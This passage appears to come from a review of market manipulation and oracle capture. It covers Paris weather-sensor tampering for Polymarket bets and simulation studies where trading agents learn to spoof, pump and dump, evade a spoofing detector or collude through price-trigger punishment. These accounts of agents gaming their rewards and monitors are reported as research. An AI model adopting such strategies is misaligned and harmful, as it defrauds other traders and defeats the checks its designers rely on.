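The clearest case of an altered reading comes from Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris, where a weather station supplied the daily high temperature for Polymarket contracts. On April 15, 2026, the temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall. It then jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. The station had recorded a similar evening spike on April 6. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, with each day's total more than double the usual amount.

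Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that one user won $14,000 on the first day and another won $20,000 on the second. The day's high would have looked settled by evening, so bets on a higher temperature were probably cheap.

Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering. It told DL News that it based the complaint on physical findings as well as the data. Members of a weather forum suggested that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but investigators have not confirmed a method or linked a bettor to the tampering. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings for take-offs and landings, so falsifying them to win a few thousand dollars could have endangered people who had nothing to do with the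 bets.

A contract on the daily high is unusually easy to capture because one reading decides it. Raising the temperature by 5°C for 12 minutes would raise the day's average by only 0.04°C. Polymarket could also take the middle value from several stations. If three stations recorded highs of 18.5°C, 18.8°C and 21.9°C, the contract would settle on 18.8°C, and someone would have to tamper with a second station to change the result much. (This wouldn't have saved Mango Markets, where Eisenberg bought on all three exchanges.)

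On April 19, four days after the second spike, Polymarket switched to a station at another Paris airport, Le Bourget. This stopped anyone from profiting by heating the old sensor, but the contract still seems to depend on a single station.

The incentive to tamper with weather data is growing. Kalshi expects its climate and weather contracts to reach $1.1 billion in annual trading, according to Gil (2026), *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*. In August 2026, Kalshi agreed to use The Weather Company's data to verify some of these contracts. Whether this helps prevent tampering depends on how the company combines readings and whether it rejects a sensor whose readings differ from those of nearby sensors.

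### Words spoken for a contract

In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by saying "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Users of Kalshi and Polymarket had bet about $84,000 on which words would be said during the call (Bloomberg Law, *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability*, 2025).

The terms of one such contract, reproduced by Accrue, named the audio of the call as the source. Armstrong did say the words, and nobody falsified the record, so an honest oracle would have to pay "yes". A vote or a second recording would lead to the same result. As with Lsusr's bet on publishing a blog post, the weakness is that one person could decide the outcome with little effort. There is no evidence that Armstrong had money on the contract, but people who had bet that he would not say the words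 still lost.

Others have tried to persuade the source. An Israeli journalist says Polymarket users pressed him to change a story about missile strikes, according to Insurance Journal. An agent with a trading account and an email address could pressure many sources this way at almost no cost, and it would need only one to comply.

### How long the corrections took

The false value usually disappeared quickly, but not soon enough to stop the payout.

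| Case | What happened to the false value | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mango Markets | Traders brought the price down within hours | Depositors, then largely token holders |
| Minerals contract | The "yes" ruling stood | People who had bet on "no" |
| Myrnohrad map | ISW removed the edit before the next working day | People who had bet against a capture |
| Paris temperature | The reading fell again, but the day's recorded high had already settled the bets | People who had bet on the earlier high |

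Traders corrected the distortion only at Mango. They couldn't do so on the three prediction-market contracts, because selling "yes" doesn't change a map or a temperature reading. Rules changed four days after the second Paris spike and about six weeks after the minerals ruling, when UMA began showing voters the clarifications. Sanctions were slower and less certain. Prosecutors charged Eisenberg after about three months, a jury convicted him after 18, and the judge reversed the convictions after 31.

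The losses also fell on different people. Prediction-market losers had chosen to bet, and the platform only moved money from one group of users to another, whereas a lending platform's depositors may not know which tokens the oracle is pricing.

### Knowing the outcome and changing it

Some suspicious bets involve no tampering with the outcome. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) reports a spike in bets on a war with Iran an hour before US strikes began. A CNN investigation described by Kennedy and colleagues found that one trader made nearly $1 million over two years by correctly predicting American and Israeli military action against Iran. Both patterns raise suspicions of inside knowledge, but neither proves it.

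If someone who knows about a planned strike buys a "yes" contract at 20 cents, the purchase moves the price towards the truth. People who use the price as a forecast are better informed, but whoever sold the contract loses money. The trade serves a designer who wants only an accurate price, though it may still be illegal, reveal a secret or drive away traders who expect to lose to insiders.

A useful test is whether the outcome would have been the same if the trader had held no contract. A clerk who has seen the plans for a strike passes this test, while someone who heats a thermometer fails. An official who can choose the hour of the strike is harder to classify. If the contract expires at midnight, the official could profit by bringing the strike forward, and investigators might never learn that it was originally planned for the next morning.

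The price can't show whether an agent predicted the outcome or tampered with the contract's data source, because it may be accurate in both cases. An agent that bet on 22°C in Paris would earn the same profit whether it used an excellent weather model or had an accomplice tamper with the airport sensor. Scoring the agent on forecasts instead of profit wouldn't help if the score used the same sensor. The designer would need to compare the contract's source with others that the agent had no reason to alter, and check the agent's actions outside the market as well as its trades.

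## Simulations in which one trader learns

Unlike people who study trading records, researchers who run a simulation know exactly what an agent's reward was, and they can rerun the same market without the agent to see what it changed. But they also write the rules for the rest of the market, so an agent may find an exploit that exists only because of those rules.

### Supplying manipulation or leaving it to be found

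The earliest of these studies, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), tested whether an agent would manipulate a market if given the means. It placed the agent on a small grid whose squares represented levels of portfolio growth. The agent always knew which square it was on. It could buy or sell either of two contracts, honestly or by spoofing, or do nothing. Each move to another square gave a reward of −1, and reaching the highest growth level gave a reward of +1. An obstacle on the grid represented a lack of willing counterparties, and spoofing moved it out of the way. The simulation represented other traders only through this rule, so they could not adapt to the agent.

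Spoofing was among the best actions in most squares. It was still among them when it moved the obstacle only 10% of the time, but not when the researchers raised the penalty for spoofing to 4.53. That figure is of little use for setting real fines, because it seems to come from the shape of the grid. From one square, spoofing reaches the goal in two moves instead of four. If the agent keeps earning 1 per move after it arrives, the two routes are equally good when the penalty is about 4.52.

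*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) describes a trading agent with no built-in manipulative actions. The agent was a list of 800 instructions, each to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing, and it observed nothing while it traded. Over 15 million simulated trading sessions, a genetic algorithm kept the most profitable lists, then combined and randomly altered them to make new ones. Each list was scored on its profit, with leftover shares valued at the asset's true value, so the agent couldn't gain by inflating the price of shares it kept.

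Under the winning list, the agent bought heavily at the start. Other traders followed the trend, so the price kept rising after the agent slowed its buying, and the agent then sold to them at the higher prices. When Mizuta repeated the search with prices that didn't respond to the agent's trades, as in a test on historical data, the agent mostly bought while the price was below its true value. An agent can therefore discover this kind of manipulation by training in a simulator where prices respond to its trades, but may never discover it if it trains only on past prices.

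The other 900 traders made the discovery much easier. On average, they gave the recent trend 100 times as much weight as the asset's true value. If the price was 1% above both its recent level and the asset's true value, a typical trader would expect it to rise by about another 1%. These traders never learned from their losses and made the same random choices in every session, so the algorithm could time its trades to those choices. Mizuta ran the full search only once and offers the result as evidence that such a discovery is possible, not that it is likely.

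In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas based the market's response on real data, measuring how often orders on Nasdaq trade depending on the balance of buy and sell orders in the order book. For Cisco shares, an offer to sell at the best price traded within five seconds 17.7% of the time when buy orders dominated the book, and 6.7% of the time when sell orders did.

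Cartea and colleagues modelled a market maker that observes its own holdings and whether the order book leans towards buyers, sellers or neither. It can place a small or a large order on either side, trade immediately, or do nothing. Its reward is the change in its wealth minus a penalty proportional to the square of its holdings. Spoofing takes two actions, placing a large order on one side and then an order on the other. They proved that if the data meet certain conditions, spoofing is part of the best strategy for some range of penalties. The data for all six stocks they tested met the conditions. Any algorithm that finds the best strategy would then learn to spoof, unless the penalty is so heavy that the agent can't risk having its large order filled.

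However, the large order differs from a small one only in that it tilts the book. The agent always withdraws it before the next step, and the model lets at most one unit of it trade, so it earns exactly what a small order would. The model also assumes that a tilt the agent creates affects other traders as much as a genuine one, but genuine tilts may coincide with news that would have moved those traders anyway. Cartea and colleagues showed that their result can hold even if the large order sometimes fails to tilt the book, but they did not let the other traders learn to ignore the tilt.

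Under some penalties, the agent preferred its large order to be filled, because the imbalanced order book then made it easier to close the position at a profit. This would complicate the legal test of intent to cancel, since the agent would be misleading other traders with an order it preferred to have filled.

### An agent that learned to spoof

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained an agent by reinforcement learning in a market with 1,010 other simulated traders, all with fixed strategies. Of these, 500 placed random orders around their own estimates of the share's value, and another 500 traded when the price differed from their estimates. The other ten were fast traders that predicted short-term price moves from the order book.

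The agent observed a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares, whether it had unfilled orders, and whether selling now would meet its profit target. It could buy immediately, place a buy order slightly below the market, refresh that order, cancel it, sell its shares, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss on each sale, minus a small cost for every message it sent to the exchange.

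Byrd first allowed the agent only three of these actions: buying immediately, selling and doing nothing. It couldn't spoof, and it averaged $405 a day. With all the actions available, it learned to spoof and averaged between $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its orders. Nobody had told it to mislead anyone. Placing an order slightly below the market is also an ordinary way to buy more cheaply.

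To discourage spoofing, Byrd trained a recogniser, a neural network that scores an agent's last 20 messages to the exchange from 0 to 1 for how much they resemble spoofing. Byrd trained it on 2.6 million sequences of messages, about 85,000 of which came from a spoofing program that Byrd had written. Its only inputs were whether each message placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or sell. In testing, it missed one spoofing sequence and wrongly flagged 36 others.

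The recogniser then guided the agent in one of two ways. The first changed the reward by multiplying the profit on a sale by 1 minus the score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.8 counted as $200. The second left the reward unchanged but made the agent less likely to choose actions that would raise the score.

| Agent | Average score | Agent's daily profit | Combined daily loss of the ten order-book traders |
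|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions only | 0.00 | $405 | $14,000 |
| All actions, no guidance | 0.76 | $61,764 | $7.0 million |
| All actions, reduced reward | 0.07 | $19,987 | $0.79 million |
| All actions, adjusted choices | 0.04 | $21,871 | $0.77 million |

(The last column combines the published averages for the fastest order-book trader and the other nine.)

The guided agents earned about two-thirds less profit than the unguided agent, and the order-book traders' losses fell by almost 90%. The unguided agent received less than 1% of what those traders lost. Nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 slower traders, so the agent's profit was again a poor measure of the harm.

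Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but the size of their profits leaves room for doubt. They earned about 50 times as much as the agent that couldn't spoof, and the order-book traders lost more than 50 times as much to the market as they did when that agent was present. Buying more patiently might explain some of this, but so would a milder form of spoofing that the recogniser scored as harmless.

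The reduced reward favoured that kind of compromise over both blatant spoofing and honest trading. Going by the averages, unguided spoofing would have earned a reward of roughly $61,764 × 0.24, or about $15,000 a day. The strategy the agent learned earned roughly $19,987 × 0.93, or $18,500, while trading honestly, like the three-action agent, would have earned $405.

Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can only discourage what the recogniser detects. This recogniser ignores order size, so a trader couldn't fool it by varying the size of its orders, as Sarao did, but other disguises might work. Byrd cites a 2020 study in which Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman trained a spoofing agent to evade a detector by making its orders look like market making.

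### When the other traders can respond

Wang and Wellman had earlier studied which traders spoofing can fool. Their 2017 paper, *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated two kinds of trader. One kind ignores the order book and relies on its own estimate of the asset's value. The other uses recent orders to estimate how likely an order at each price is to trade, then picks the price with the highest expected gain. False orders can directly mislead only the second kind.

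Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) developed this model further. Their spoofer doesn't learn. It sees the order book and keeps a false buy order for 200 units just behind the best bid, moving the order instantly so that it never trades. The other traders can adapt, but only by choosing from a list of 11 strategies. The researchers looked for equilibria, meaning mixtures of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching to another strategy on the list.

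In most of the simulated markets without a spoofer, at least some traders read the order book, which generally made prices more accurate. When the researchers added a spoofer, fewer traders read the book, but in most markets some still did. Each of them was better off reading the book, even with false orders in it, than ignoring it. Adaptation therefore reduced the number of traders a spoofer could fool, but usually not to zero.

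The spoofer's extra profit was small. It could already make money without false orders by buying below the asset's average value and selling above it. False orders raised its average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 in markets with 28 other traders, and from 46.3 to 50.5 in markets with 65. In a separate test, the spoofer only pushed the price and never traded. The traders who read the order book together lost an average of 184 in the smaller markets, while those who ignored it gained 19. The rest of the loss came from trades that would have benefited both sides but no longer happened.

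An exchange can also make spoofing harder by showing less of the order book. Wang and colleagues hid the best one, two or four price levels on each side. A visible false order then had to sit further from the current price, where it had less influence, and the spoofer couldn't easily tell how many real orders were ahead of it. This greatly reduced the price distortion and the spoofer's gain.

Hiding prices from the spoofer also hid them from honest traders. When one or two price levels were hidden, most of the traders who had used the order book kept using it. When four were hidden, far fewer did in some markets, especially those where the asset's value changed sharply, and prices in those markets became less accurate. The spoofer could try to uncover the hidden prices with small test orders, but this took repeated attempts and risked accidental trades, and the researchers judged it not worthwhile.

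In simulations by Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), spoofing was also much less profitable, and less harmful to others, when liquidity was high.

### A learner against a price formula

In their July 2026 study, Tsaknaki and colleagues set prices with a formula instead of simulating other traders. They used the concave formula described earlier, which allows profitable round trips, and added random noise. They asked whether an agent could find a profitable round trip from limited experience, and whether it would do better than a trader who knew the form of the formula but had to estimate its parameters.

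Each episode has 21 steps. At each step the agent observes the time, its holdings and the price, and chooses how much to buy or sell, up to 15 units. It must end the episode with no holdings. It trained for 500 episodes using a reinforcement learning method in which one neural network chooses the trades and another estimates the resulting reward. By the end of training, it bought throughout the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last one.

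Tsaknaki and colleagues tested the trained agent on 1,000 new episodes at each of three levels of volatility (the size of the random price moves). They compared it with two strategies calculated from the true formula and two calculated from estimates. The table shows average profit per episode in ten-thousandths of a unit of money, with the t-statistic in brackets. The t-statistic is the average divided by its margin of uncertainty, and values above about 2 rarely arise by chance.

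| Method | Low volatility (0.002) | Medium (0.003) | High (0.0168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent | 5 (3.26) | 5 (2.34) | 11 (0.83) |
| True formula, one buying rate and one selling rate | 13 (2.39) | 14 (1.75) | 32 (0.70) |
| True formula, any sequence of trades | 23 (2.22) | 25 (1.58) | 48 (0.54) |
| Formula estimated from 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Formula estimated from 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |

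The estimated formulas have no single t-statistic, because the researchers repeated the whole procedure 100 times and averaged the results.

At medium volatility, the learning agent made a statistically significant profit (t = 2.34). The strategy with full knowledge of the formula earned five times as much, but its profit was not statistically significant. The agent's results varied less because it traded in much smaller amounts. Its t-statistic is good evidence that its average profit was above zero, but not that it traded better than the others.

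No method made a statistically significant profit at high volatility, but manipulation may still have been profitable. In this model, the random price moves cancel out on average, so a fixed round trip has the same expected profit at every volatility, but the added noise makes that profit harder to detect. If the agent's true average profit was 0.0005 per episode, the test would have needed about 30,000 episodes at high volatility, instead of 1,000, for an expected t-statistic of 2.

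The high volatility is also the realistic one, since Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on Microsoft's share price and chose the size of the price impact to match it. The other two levels are less than a fifth as high, so the agent's significant profits came from markets far calmer than the calibrated one.

The formula itself favours manipulation. With δ, the exponent on trade size, set to 0.1, a trade of 20 units moves the price only 35% more than a trade of one unit. Twenty separate purchases of one unit therefore push the price up about 15 times as far as a single sale of 20 units pushes it down. A real market with this property would quickly attract other traders to exploit it, but this simulation has no such traders.

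### How much of the strategy was built in?

The published training reward credits the agent for buying, even though buying costs money. The reward for each step is Sv − κv², where S is the price, v is the amount bought (negative for a sale) and κ sets the temporary cost of trading. Buying one unit at a price of 10 adds almost 10 to the reward, while the agent's cash falls by slightly more than 10. Tsaknaki and colleagues link the agent's tendency to buy to this formula. When they reversed the sign of the first term so that the reward matched the cash flow, the agent sold during the first 20 steps instead.

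The rule that the agent must end with no holdings forces the selling half of the strategy. An agent that has bought for 20 steps has to sell everything in one trade at the last step, whether or not it has learned that this is profitable. The reward and the rule together therefore produce the outline of a pump and dump. They can also produce the reverse, in which the agent sells short for 20 steps and then buys everything back in one trade. This is equally profitable in expectation because the formula treats purchases and sales alike.

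The agent still had to learn how much to trade, because trade size can determine whether it makes a profit. Suppose it buys x units at each of the first 20 steps and then sells them all. With the study's parameters, the expected profit is 0.021x^1.1 − 0.126x², which is positive when x is below about 0.14 and negative above that. The agent could trade up to 15 units at a time, and it learned to make smaller trades during training.

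A trader could do about as well without learning anything, though. Buying 0.05 units at every step and selling at the end has an expected profit of about 0.00046, close to the agent's 0.0005. The profit would also vary between episodes by nearly the same amount as the agent's. This fixed rule would have been a useful comparison, because it shows how much any cautious buyer could expect to make in this set-up.

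The variation in the agent's results also suggests that it traded similar amounts at all three volatilities. If the researchers retrained it for each one, as their account implies, learning from profit does not easily explain this. At high volatility, the margin of uncertainty in the average profit over 500 episodes would be almost four times the profit, so the agent's results would have given it little evidence of whether the strategy was working.

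The significance test is also limited to the profits of a trained agent, so it can't show how reliably training produces one that makes money. The agent came to favour buying in all four separate training runs, but Tsaknaki and colleagues don't report how the profits differed between runs.

Their comparison with estimated formulas still suggests that a manipulator can lose heavily by relying on poor estimates. Strategies based on estimates from 500 orders lost heavily on average at every volatility because the estimates were so inaccurate. With 5,000 orders and low volatility, strategies based on estimates earned more than twice as much as the learning agent. The agent avoided the large losses by trading in small amounts, possibly without having learned much about the market.

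A more convincing experiment would reward the agent with its actual cash flow, let it choose when to sell, and include other traders who could learn to trade against it. The study shows that an agent can learn a profitable manipulation when the price formula allows one and the training set-up encourages it, but it doesn't test whether traders who also learn would stop the agent.

### Good revenue from the wrong prices

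An agent can also earn a respectable reward while behaving quite differently from how its designer intended. *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) simulated two hotels, each with 100 rooms to sell over 30 days. An agent trained with revenue as its reward set one hotel's prices. In the final set-up, the agent observed its hotel's unsold rooms and pace of bookings, market conditions, and the competitor's last three prices. It could choose from seven prices between 100 and 220. The competitor followed a fixed rule, charging more as its rooms filled and the date of the stay approached.

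The designers wanted the agent to learn the same discipline. One early version earned about 104 per available room by filling 95% of its rooms at an average price of 109. A later version that priced like the competitor earned 108 by filling 77% at an average of 140. On revenue alone, the early version was only 4% behind, even though it sold most of its rooms cheaply and hardly adjusted its prices to demand.

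Zhu and Chang found the problem by comparing occupancy, average prices and how often each hotel charged each price. To fix it, they trained a model to predict the range of prices the competitor might charge in a given situation, then penalised the agent for departing from that range. The agent's revenue, occupancy and prices then closely matched the competitor's.

This was an improvement for the hotel, which got the pricing discipline it wanted, but not for guests, because the hotel had learned to charge about the same as its rival instead of undercutting it.

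## Simulations in which several traders learn

The agent in the hotel simulation faced a single rival that followed a fixed rule. In a real market, the competitors may be learning too. The case for market rewards relies on this, because traders who adapt are supposed to make an exploit unprofitable. But traders who learn from their own profits have no particular reason to keep prices accurate. They might learn to compete less if that would earn them all more.

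### How Q-learning works

Economists have studied this possibility with Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods. The agent keeps a table with a row for every situation it might face and a column for every action it could take. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation.

In each round the agent finds the row for its current situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks at random instead, because it learns nothing about actions it never tries. It then observes its profit and its next situation, and updates the one cell it used:

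new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next row)

Here α is the weight given to new experience, and ρ makes later profits count for less than immediate ones. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) sets α to 0.01 and ρ to 0.95. Suppose a cell holds 100, the trade earns 8, and the best cell in the next row holds 98. The new experience is worth 8 + 0.95 × 98 = 101.1, so the cell rises to about 100.01, and every other cell stays the same.

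The agent acts almost entirely at random at first, then less randomly as training continues, until it just follows its table. Any wrong estimate it has stopped testing by then stays wrong.

### Two traders who know the payout

Dou and colleagues put two of these agents into a market based on Kyle's model. Each round has a new asset that pays out at the end. Both agents know the payout in advance and choose how much to buy or sell. The market also includes the usual noise traders and a large group of investors who ignore news about the payout, selling when the price is above its usual level and buying when it is below. A market maker sets the price, weighing accuracy against the cost of holding a large inventory. In the main experiments, the price depends almost entirely on the balance of buy and sell orders.

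Suppose the asset pays $100 on average but will pay $110 this round, and each share bought raises the price by a cent. If each agent maximises its own profit for the round, given what the other does, each buys 333 shares. If they acted as a cartel and maximised their joint profit, each would buy 250. The last row of the table shows what the trained agents' results would mean in this example.

| | Shares each agent buys | Price | Profit for each agent |
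|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 333 | $106.67 | $1,111 |
| Perfect cartel | 250 | $105.00 | $1,250 |
| Trained agents, little noise | 292 | $105.83 | $1,215 |

Dou and colleagues scored collusion on a scale from 0 (competitive profits) to 1 (cartel profits). With very little noise trading, the agents averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 runs, and their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The agents could not communicate, and neither had any information about whom it was trading against, since each tracked only prices, payouts, its own orders and its own profits.

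The extra profit is small because even a perfect cartel of two traders would earn only 12.5% more than two competing traders. The effect on price accuracy is larger. In the example, the price ends $3.33 short of the payout under competition and $4.17 short with the trained agents, an error 25% larger. A designer who chose profit as the reward in order to get accurate prices would see the reward rise as the prices became less accurate. The agents would place somewhat smaller orders than their information justified, and the trading records would contain no false orders or unusual cancellations.

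### Punishing a price that moves too far

Either agent could still earn more in a single round by buying more shares than the other. If it bought 354 shares while the other bought 292, it would make $1,254, a gain of $39. The price would reach $106.46 instead of $105.83, and the other agent could respond to that in the next round.

Each agent's situation consists of the last round's price, the last round's payout and the current payout, so its table can distinguish a price that moved too far from one that moved the usual amount. The trained agents trade cautiously after a moderate move and aggressively after a large one. Aggressive trading pushes both agents' profits towards the competitive level. In the example, a full return to competition would cost each agent $104 a round, so punishment doesn't need to be certain or last long to outweigh the $39 gain.

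Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. Dou and colleagues tested for it by adding one artificial noise order after training. On average, the agents didn't react to an order equal to 0.25% of their usual trade. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off about equally aggressive trading in the next round, which continued more weakly in the round after that. When the researchers retrained the agents without letting them see the last price, the collusion score fell to zero. This is good evidence that the high profits depended on punishment and weren't an accident of training.

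The agents were not programmed to threaten each other. Early in training, when both act mostly at random, large orders earn a lot because the opponent often leaves much of the profit untaken. As random actions become rarer, both agents place large orders and their profits fall. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that smaller orders earn more after a moderate price move. Once both trade this way, most moves are moderate, so the agents keep returning to the situation in which smaller orders earn more. After a large move, their tables still favour aggressive trading, which acts as a punishment.

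The strategy fails when random orders hide what the other agent did. On a scale where a typical surprise in the payout is $10, noise in the low-noise market usually moved the price by about a fifth of a cent, so a 63-cent deviation would be obvious. Punishment was still the main mechanism when noise moved the price by about 5 cents, but not when it moved the price by about 40 cents.

"Low noise" means almost no random trading. In Kyle's one-round model, the insider's orders vary exactly as much as the noise traders' orders. In the low-noise market, each agent's orders varied more than a thousand times as much as the noise traders' orders. The agents traded mostly against the investors who ignored news, and Dou and colleagues proved that price-trigger collusion is impossible if there are too few of these investors. Informed traders then have to trade so cautiously to protect their information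 that the price reveals too little about what each of them did.

In an earlier version under the same title, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) point out a paradox in which informative prices help the agents monitor each other and collude, and the collusion makes prices less informative. An exchange could prevent this by hiding recent prices, but then nobody else could use them either.

### Giving up on large orders too soon

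With more noise, the agents can't punish each other reliably, but their profits are still above the competitive level because of a mistake in learning.

Suppose a large order earns $6 on average and a small one earns $5. If a run of bad luck lowers the agent's estimate for large orders to $4, it switches to small ones. It then has little reason to try a large order again, so the estimate stays at $4. If a run of good luck had instead raised the estimate to $8, the agent would have kept placing large orders and learned that they earn only $6. Underestimates of what large orders earn therefore last longer than overestimates. Large orders also lose more when noise traders push the price the wrong way, so the agent is especially likely to abandon them.

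Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. An agent that does it alone earns less than it could, but when both do it, both hold back and earn more. More noise makes the mistake worse, so the collusion score falls at first as noise increases and then rises again. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 summary of the research, Goldstein says there is no collusion at middling levels of noise. But the 2025 paper describes profits above the competitive level at every noise level, with the smallest excess at middling ones.

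A better competitor would probably affect the two mechanisms very differently. An agent that discovered the true value of large orders could take profit from an over-pruning rival without facing a threat of punishment. The 2024 version acknowledges that this form of collusion works "provided they use equally naive algorithms". An article about the research in Knowledge at Wharton suggests that AI traders may share such biases because firms develop them from the same foundation models. If so, an agent could face many competitors making the same mistake. In the low-noise market, by contrast, an agent that recognised the benefit of a larger order would still have to consider the reaction to it.

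### Market makers that stop cutting their prices

Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo found a similar failure to compete among simulated market makers, and summarised their findings in HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026). Investors buy from whichever algorithm offers the lowest price, so each algorithm should undercut the others until none makes a profit. At that point, a market maker's earnings from ordinary customers just cover its losses to customers who know more than it does.

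The algorithms cut their prices at first but stopped too early, and sometimes ended up quoting almost twice the competitive price. They correctly learned to charge more when they were at greater risk of selling too cheaply to someone better informed, but they didn't learn how much they could gain by undercutting each other.

According to Dou and colleagues, these market makers don't remember past prices, so they can't be punishing each other. Their problem is closer to over-pruning, meaning that the algorithms stop experimenting before they have enough evidence to judge undercutting, since the profit from undercutting in any one trade depends heavily on luck.

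Prices were still too high after about a million simulated trades, and the researchers estimate that the algorithms might need billions to correct them. A real market would have changed long before then. Even with unlimited data, whether more training helped would depend on why the agents weren't competing. More experience can correct a mistaken estimate, but the agents in the low-noise market needed a great deal of experience to learn their punishments.

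Smaller price steps can also backfire. Exchanges set a minimum gap between prices, called the tick size. A smaller tick makes it cheaper to undercut a rival, but it also gives the algorithms more prices to test. An algorithm that spreads a million trials evenly over 10 prices tries each one 100,000 times. Halving the tick gives it about 20 prices and 50,000 trials of each. In some of the simulations, this slowed learning so much that investors paid more. This is of some practical interest because US regulators have started to reduce the tick for some stocks from a cent to half a cent.

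The algorithms also raised prices quickly when conditions reduced their profits but were slow to lower them when conditions improved. Greater uncertainty about an asset's value or about demand for it widened the gap between buying and selling prices.

Adding more algorithms to the market made the gain from undercutting clearer, and prices gradually moved towards the competitive level. The standard remedy for weak competition therefore still worked, although an investor would have overpaid in the meantime.

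### Agents that plan ahead

A second project by the same three economists concerns agents that make a price respond too much to news, whereas holding back information makes it respond too little. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with a few informed traders, some trend followers who buy when prices rise, and arbitrageurs with limited power to correct pricing errors. The informed traders buy together after good news and push the price above what the asset is actually worth. Trend followers join in, and the informed traders then sell to them. The same plan can work in reverse, starting with sales that push the price too low.

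Mizuta's single agent had already learned to profit from trend followers by buying and then selling. Here, several separate agents coordinate that whole sequence, which is harder than agreeing to trade less.

Suppose two agents each hold 1,000 shares of an asset worth $110 and have pushed its price up to $120. Each share sold lowers the price by half a cent. If they sell at the same pace, both receive an average of $115 per share. If one sells everything first, it averages $117.50 and the other averages $112.50. Each therefore has an incentive to sell before the other, and an agent that expects this has an incentive to sell even earlier. As a result, the manipulation can fail before the price has risen very far.

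Dou calls this time inconsistency, because a plan that all the agents like at the start stops being in their interest once the bubble is large. Also, if an agent drops out early, no large bubble forms, and the others then have little means of punishing it.

In the experiments, agents with a planning module overcame both problems without communicating. Goldstein calls ordinary Q-learning "reactive" because its estimates come from what happened after earlier actions. It can account for later profits, but only by experiencing them and passing them back through the table one step at a time. Until then, buying an overpriced asset looks like a mistake. A planning agent also predicts how its trades will change later situations, so it can recognise that an expensive purchase is worthwhile if trend followers will pay even more.

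After fundamental value rose, the planning agents pushed the price above it and then sold to bring the price back down. Ordinary Q-learning agents in the same market didn't do this. The planning agents sustained this plan with a more elaborate version of the price-trigger strategy. In a presentation of the results, Goldstein (2026) calls the coordinated selling a "crash-like reversal".

Here the price eventually returns to the right level, but the agents themselves bring it there and profit as it falls. A quick correction would therefore not be evidence that other traders had defeated the scheme. However, the result depends on strong trend following.

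### From the simulator to the exchange

Goldstein considers these results "quite credible" as evidence about AI in real markets. He reasons that people may behave differently in a laboratory than at work, whereas an algorithm cannot distinguish the two.

The argument holds for the algorithm but not for the market where it trains. A Q-learning agent's table reflects what was profitable in that market, so a different market would produce a different table. The 2024 version of the first paper is more modest, describing the study as qualitative and a proof of concept. The main doubts are about how long the agents trained, how few there were, and who was losing money to them.

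Dou and colleagues ran each simulation until every agent's strategy had not changed for a million consecutive rounds. This took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds, depending on the experiment. At one round per second during US trading hours, that would take about 3.5 to 8,500 years. Trading can be much faster, but each round in this market also requires an asset to expire and its payout to become known.

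The researchers reply that hedge funds often train their algorithms in simulated markets before using them in real ones. That answers the objection about time, but two rival firms would normally train their agents separately, each against its own guess about the competition. An agent that had learned to punish one simulated rival might misread the orders of a real one. A more informative experiment would train agents separately and test whether they still colluded when first placed in the same market.

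The number of competitors is a more serious limit. The main experiments had two informed agents, and adding more reduced the collusion score under both mechanisms. (A lower score doesn't always mean a smaller gain. A perfect cartel of ten would roughly triple each member's profit, compared with the 12.5% available to a cartel of two, so ten agents could have a much lower score and still gain more from holding back.)

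Collusion also attracts newcomers. In the earlier example, a third trader who knew the payout could make $278 in its first round by joining two traders who were competing, but $434 by joining the two trained agents, because the agents had left more of the news out of the price. The newcomer would make 56% more, while the agents had gained only about 9% from holding back. Competition from new entrants is supposed to correct such a distortion, but a simulation with a fixed number of traders leaves out entry. The correction works only if other people can get the same information.

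In both projects, the traders who lose money keep losing it without changing their strategies. In the first, investors who ignore news sell to the agents too cheaply round after round. Dou and colleagues argue that such investors can be rational, for example if they are pension funds that buy options as insurance and care more about protection than the exact price. That seems plausible for some of them. It is harder to explain as rational the behavior of trend followers who buy into one bubble after another. If they learned to stop, the planning agents would lose their source of profit. Goldstein expects people to remain in markets alongside AI agents because people have information that the algorithms lack. Such a mixed market could behave quite differently from either simulation.

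The objection that Q-learning is too simple to represent modern trading systems is weaker, because simplicity helps only one of the two mechanisms. Better learners would probably make fewer over-pruning mistakes, but price-trigger collusion became stronger when Dou and colleagues let their agents see longer price histories or past orders. It also persisted under reasonable changes to the learning settings and when the market maker used Q-learning too. When agents gave less weight to future profits, price-trigger collusion weakened, as expected, while over-pruning hardly changed.

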